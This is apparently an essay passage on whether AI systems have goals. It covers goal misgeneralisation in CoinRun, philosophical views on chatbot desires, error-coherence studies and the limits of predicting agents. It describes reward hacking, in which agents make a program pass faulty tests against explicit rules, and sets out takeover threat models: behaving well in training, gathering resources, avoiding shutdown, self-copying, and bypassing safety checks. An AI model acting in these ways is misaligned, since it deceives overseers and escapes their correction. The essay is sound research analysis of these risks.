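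One objection to using probes to detect goals is that different networks, or different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal, such as finding cheese, by entirely different mechanisms. A probe trained on some of them may therefore not work on the rest. Another objection is that a goal may depend on facts outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing it as cheese.

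To show that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, one study trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. It then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The weights must contain much information about the task, since anyone could run a network on examples of both tasks and see which it sorted better. The classifier failed to extract that information. Sorting points is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, and researchers who study one network closely don't need a signature that all networks share. The five Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined had developed the same kinds of channels in separate training runs, so mechanisms may vary less than the argument requires. The mouse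 that seeks yellow things is a better objection, because it suggests that a represented goal may stand for something simpler than the goal an observer would name.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every score depends on a choice of outcomes, situations and models. This doesn't make the score a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but two people who agree on that will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. That seems worthwhile, though someone would still have to decide which simulated behaviour counts as goal-directed.

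### Do chatbots want anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have goals. According to interpretationism, a system has desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that an interpretationist could accept that language models have beliefs and desires, and that this would explain how the models can coin a name for something new, whereas a photocopier can only pass on names that people have already used. Lederman and Mahowald add that on this view very simple creatures might have desires too, and that the view implies nothing about consciousness.

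If chatbots do have desires, it isn't obvious what has them. The same model may act like a cautious adviser in one conversation and a pirate in another. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the view that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, as Goldstein explained in a comment on pauldfr's blog. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to the conversation, but he attributes "quasi-desires" to it, which lets him describe its behaviour without settling whether the desires are genuine.

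Critics deny that AI systems have goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, say that the models want nothing because they aren't sentient, but they also measure something similar to preferences. When they asked models to divide money, most models favoured equal shares, but rewording the task reliably shifted them towards keeping more.

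An interpretationist can reject the appeal to sentience, since interpretationism doesn't require it. The shifting preferences are harder to explain. Suppose a model chooses an equal split 90% of the time with one wording and 10% of the time with another. If we combine the two, it chooses equality half the time and scores zero for wanting it. If we treat each wording as producing a separate agent, one scores 0.37 for wanting equality and the other scores 0.37 for wanting the larger share. Goldstein and Lederman's view therefore predicts better in this case. But its defenders could explain away any inconsistency by saying that a new agent has appeared, so they need to show that desires remain stable within a conversation.

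*Do LLMs Have Desires* objects that researchers usually ask a model to choose between two outcomes, whereas a real desire also motivates effort. The paper proposes telling a model that a certain outcome will follow if it does well on a task, then checking whether it works harder for the outcomes it says it prefers. This is a good test, and Everitt and colleagues' method could supply the measure of effort. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also require stable dispositions to act, not just internal representations. They argue that language models have such representations, but find the evidence about the dispositions inconclusive.

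### One chatbot, three explanations

An Anthropic report on its Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), found that Claude consistently avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful or philosophical ones. Suppose a chatbot with similar tendencies chooses a harmless task over a harmful one 98% of the time. It scores about 0.60 for avoiding harm, out of a possible 0.69. By Dennett's standard, it wants to avoid harm, at least in the situations tested.

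Someone who thinks goal-directed behaviour requires a represented goal would say that this remains to be shown. The chatbot would need a state that represents harm as something to avoid, and changing that state should alter which tasks the chatbot chooses without altering what it believes the tasks would lead to. An instruction in the prompt or a pattern of internal activity might qualify, although *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't identify a desire from internal activity alone and must also study behaviour.

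On the stored-policy view, training has made the chatbot likely to refuse requests that resemble those its developers marked as harmful. It can refuse them without predicting any harm. The goal of avoiding harm belongs to the developers, or to the training process as a whole, and is tacit in the chatbot.

On the inference view, the chatbot produces the reply that is probable given everything it has read. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a prompt sets up a dialogue and the model continues it in the same style. If the prompt sets up a considerate assistant, the model will probably choose the harmless task, because such an assistant would. Training on rewards then shifts the probabilities. As with the levers for cherry and lemon drinks, the chatbot's choices alone don't show how much is due to its starting probabilities and how much to the reward.

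These explanations can all be partly true of the same chatbot. Its prompt might contain an instruction to protect a customer's data, its training might have left it with a habit of refusing requests that mention weapons, and its polite manner might come from the kind of character whose dialogue it is continuing.

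## Predicting behaviour in new situations

The rival explanations of the chatbot all fit its past refusals. They differ in what they lead us to expect when a request is unlike anything in its training. Suppose somebody splits a dangerous request into ten steps that each look harmless:

| What explains the chatbot's behaviour | What to expect when conditions change | The split request |
|---|---|---|
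| A represented goal and planning | New means to the same end | It works out where the steps lead and refuses |
| A stored policy | The old response, whether or not it still suits | It helps, because no step resembles the requests it learned to refuse |
| Inference from context | Whatever is probable given the conversation and the training | It probably helps with the tenth step if it has already helped with nine |
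| A goal that an observer attributes | More of the same, as far as the observed pattern extends | No clear prediction if nobody has seen it handle split requests |

These predictions have exceptions. A planner with a false belief about the steps would help too, and a stored policy might refuse if its training had included many split requests. But researchers can still learn a lot by training an agent in one kind of situation and then changing one feature of that situation.

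### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave the only reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. They also saw it in mazes, where agents trained to reach cheese in one corner still went to that corner after the cheese was moved.

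An agent heading for the end of a level often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level could also find coins placed elsewhere.

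It is harder to say what the original agents had learned. To test whether they were heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made it passable. The agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no detectable difference to its estimates. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's values would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

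"It wants to go right" and "it runs a rightward habit" both fit these results, provided the habit includes jumping over pits and dodging monsters. In most levels, an agent with this habit would do the same as one that represented the right-hand end and planned a way there. In a separate experiment on a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that an agent was heading for some square with the explanation that it was following a policy with no goal. When an agent went to where its target used to be, the first explanation had a probability of 0.9999. Like other measures of goal-directedness, this one compares descriptions of behaviour, so a stored rule that led to the old location would get the same score.

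A better test would use a level where the path to the right is a dead end and the agent can reach the right-hand end only by first walking a long way left. A planner aiming for the right-hand end would turn back, while an agent with a rightward habit would keep pressing against the dead end. The agent would need enough practice at walking left to show that it could, but not so much that it learned the detour as another habit. Researchers could also look for internal activity that represents the right-hand end, change it, and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

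Some existing results hint at habit. *CoinRun* describes a situation in which the standard agent stayed stuck, while an agent trained by a different method turned back for the coin. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents that collected far more keys than they needed to open chests. One corner of the screen displayed the keys they held, and the agents sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach those keys. This looks like a learned tendency to approach anything key-shaped, although an agent that wanted more keys might do the same if it mistook the display for part of the maze.

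In a third game, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer who had inferred from their earlier behaviour that they wanted the yellow line would have had no basis for predicting this, because colour and shape had always gone together.

### Where arguments about AI risk need a goal

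Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems will pursue ends that conflict with human interests, and that they will do so by planning. Ngo and colleagues make this argument for systems that developers train first on large amounts of data and then with feedback from people. Only some of its steps need a represented goal:

| Step | Does it need a represented goal? |
|---|---|
| People reward answers that look good, including some that only look good | No |
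| The system learns to exploit this, especially where it is unlikely to get caught | No, a learned response to signs of checking could be enough |
| It comes to plan towards a goal that conflicts with human interests and carries over to new situations | Yes |
| It behaves well during training so that it can pursue this goal later | Yes |
| After its release, it gathers resources and avoids shutdown because these help it reach the goal | Yes, although a habit could lead to some of the same actions |

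The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* calls the premise behind the last three steps "consequentialist planning". The premise is that training, by default, gives a system preferences about outcomes, and that these preferences stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the end of each training task. It also holds that the system chooses its actions because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

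The essay accepts that AI systems will act flexibly towards goals. Its main objection is that a system can pursue some outcome in every task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them. An assistant might set reminders so that one user gets to a meeting next Thursday, then investigate a scientific question for another. Each prompt supplies a goal, and the assistant need not have a further goal that both tasks serve. A lasting goal might even lower the system's reward in training by competing with the task at hand.

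Some authors argue that hidden misaligned goals are likely because so many different ones would lead to good behaviour in training. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* responds with Quintin Pope's parody of this argument, in which an image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw the picture that the user requested. Many different llamas would be compatible with the same final picture, but nobody expects image generators to do this. Counting possible goals therefore proves little unless we already have a reason to expect a goal of that kind.

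Another objection is that an agent that keeps its goals separate from its learned behaviour has to use computation to plan at every choice, and may need to know about parts of the world that rarely affect its reward. If the same situations keep recurring, training may well favour stored policies.

The usual reply to the cost objection is that developers deliberately train systems for long, difficult tasks. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay criticising a study of AI errors, points out that AI companies put considerable effort into systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. One reader of the essay added that companies are eager to do well on a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, which rewards models for staying on track during longer tasks. The reply is a good one because a long project is likely to produce situations for which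 the system has no stored response.

It is a weaker answer to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, since a prompt can supply the goal of a six-month project as easily as that of a ten-minute one. But the distinction offers less protection as projects get longer, because a system that pursues one instruction for six months has time to gather resources and reasons to avoid interruption. The essay replies that a reason to do something is not always a sufficient reason. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have other values that outweigh it. Whether AI systems will have such values, and keep them under pressure, depends on their training.

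### Could stored policies be just as dangerous?

A system can do lasting harm even if it has a goal only because of its prompt. A reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagined an AI system whose prompt contains a typo that gives it a harmful goal. The system breaks into other computers and starts copies of itself with the same prompt. Each copy gets the harmful goal from the prompt and spreads the prompt further.

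Some harmful behaviour may not require a represented goal. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without representing a goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a scenario in which companies deploy many AI systems and keep training them on the results. Behaviour that gains influence might then survive and spread, much as natural selection preserves useful traits, even if no system set out to gain influence.

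A worm usually stops spreading when engineers fix the flaw it uses, whereas a planner would look for another flaw, which makes planners more dangerous in this respect. But stored policies can be very general. An agent trained on thousands of programming tasks might learn to get around whatever blocks its progress, and might treat a safety check like any other obstacle. It could do a lot of damage before anyone found a situation its habits couldn't handle.

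Whether a system plans using a separate goal state or follows a stored policy may matter more for preventing harm than for estimating how bad it could be. Engineers might be able to correct many of a planner's actions at once by changing its goal state. With a stored policy, they may have to find and retrain each harmful response, but the system is less likely to invent a way around a safeguard that works.

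### Agents that copied a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much an agent's willingness to break a rule can depend on context. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway. Most of the agents used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

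Some agents worked alone, while others could read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with labels that said whether each had been "accepted" or "rejected". These results come from several of the 17 experiments:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
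| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents in the table had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so the differences came from their context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Only 32% did so among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. We would expect this from inference based on context, and it gives little support to the idea that the agents had a lasting goal of cheating.

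Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show the agent a method that works. Permission seems to matter, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated even though they had no cheat to copy and had read only a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. But permission can't easily explain why a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost certainly rejected.

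The agents might also have represented a short-term goal of getting their work accepted. They would have learned the goal from the sentence about acceptance and the method from a teammate's cheat. To test this, researchers could show agents a cheat that was accepted on one problem, then give them another problem where that cheat fails but a different one would work. Agents that represented the goal should look for the different cheat, while agents continuing a pattern should try the old one.

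The effect of context differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the inference view, its training had made cheating unlikely even in that context. A represented goal of following the rules, or a strong habit of reporting faulty tests, would explain the result equally well.

### Goals that researchers put there

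Another approach is to train a model to pursue a hidden goal and test whether investigators who haven't been told the goal can find it, as Marks and colleagues did with a language model in 2025. Such audits are a good test of the investigators' methods because someone knows the right answer, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces hidden goals. Finding the goal also doesn't establish that the model represents it, since a stored policy could produce the same behaviour.

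Narrow training may not produce a stable goal or character. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity or indifference would rarely explain a contradiction. Another AI model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

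Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, on a measure that gives less weight to rare answers. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with narrow extra training, mostly of a kind used to study misaligned AI. This training raised the number of positions by roughly 10% to 130%. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler in reply to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?".

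That mistake is hard to explain if the model had adopted Hitler's identity and goals, and fits better with a stored tendency to mention Hitler. However, the two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of their contradictions. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in the versions where the researchers tried it, so a goal that came from broader training might be much more stable.

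### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an AI system pursues a wrong goal, we might expect its mistakes to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

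Suppose two robots try to stop at the Pole. The first stops two miles east of it on half its journeys and four miles east on the rest. Its average stopping point is three miles east, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is 10%. The second stops three miles east or three miles west equally often. Its average stopping point is the Pole, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%.

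Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors were, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in the Qwen-3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

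*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure does not reflect how large the errors are. A third robot that always stopped within a few feet of the Pole, equally often on either side, would also have an error-incoherence of 100%, although it would be by far the best at getting there. In a reply to the essay, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Graham and colleagues add that, in the same data, larger models become more consistent by most conventional measures.

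Models can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyses 8,000 runs by AI agents. In 61 cases, a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently, which leaves about 36 real errors.

Whether a system's errors are consistent or inconsistent isn't enough to identify what is going on inside it. Consistent errors can come from a planner with a wrong goal or from a compass robot with a bent needle. A planner with unreliable information makes inconsistent errors, as does a model that chooses at random among several probable replies. Hägele and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the errors of the models they tested on long tasks mostly come from one stable wrong goal. They don't show that the models lacked goals, and those models are now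 well behind the most capable ones. Where errors are consistent, researchers could block the usual route to the wrong outcome and see whether the system finds another.

### The limits of behavioural evidence

Even when we know that an agent plans and what it wants, we may not be able to predict what it will do next from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that chooses the best action according to its world model. They assume that the agent's predictions are correct in its familiar environment, and that an observer can see its choices and their results there.

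In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Some patients naturally have healthy blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. In a simplified form, the observer's data look like this:

| | Share of patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally healthy blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
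| Other patients | 60% | 33% | 33% |

In the familiar environment, B helps 60% of patients overall and A helps 40%. But nobody has seen how the other patients would respond to either treatment once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. One world model that fits all the data predicts that, with the drug, A will help 20% of patients and B will help 80%. Another fits equally well and predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

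The data still limit how many patients each treatment could help. If none of the other patients responded to A, it would help 20% of all patients, and if all of them did, it would help 80%. For B, the range is 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so either treatment might look better to the AI. If 90% of patients naturally had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates as before, the range would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A. In general, an agent is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Evidence from several environments also makes prediction easier. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any choice if the agent knows that something will change but not how.

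Uncertainty about the agent's goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors count as successes. If the AI used the doctors' measure, the original data would allow its expected success rate for B to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above. With its own idea of health, the range widens to between 64 points below and 82 points above. If we knew nothing about how its idea of health related to the doctors' measure, its past behaviour would not limit the range.

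A stored policy would be easier to predict here, because a system with a fixed rule of giving B would keep giving B whether or not it was still the better treatment. It would therefore help to know from a system's internal activity whether it works out the effects of the second drug at all. If it does, researchers could try to find its prediction for the unobserved patients, change it, and check whether the system's choice changes too. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the structure of the agent's world model can narrow the range of possible choices.

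In CoinRun, internal evidence might have warned researchers before anyone moved the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that its CoinRun agent did not represent the coin. Failing to find a representation doesn't prove that it is absent, since the network might store the information in a form the researchers did not look for. But that failure would have been a good reason to test the agent with the coin somewhere else.
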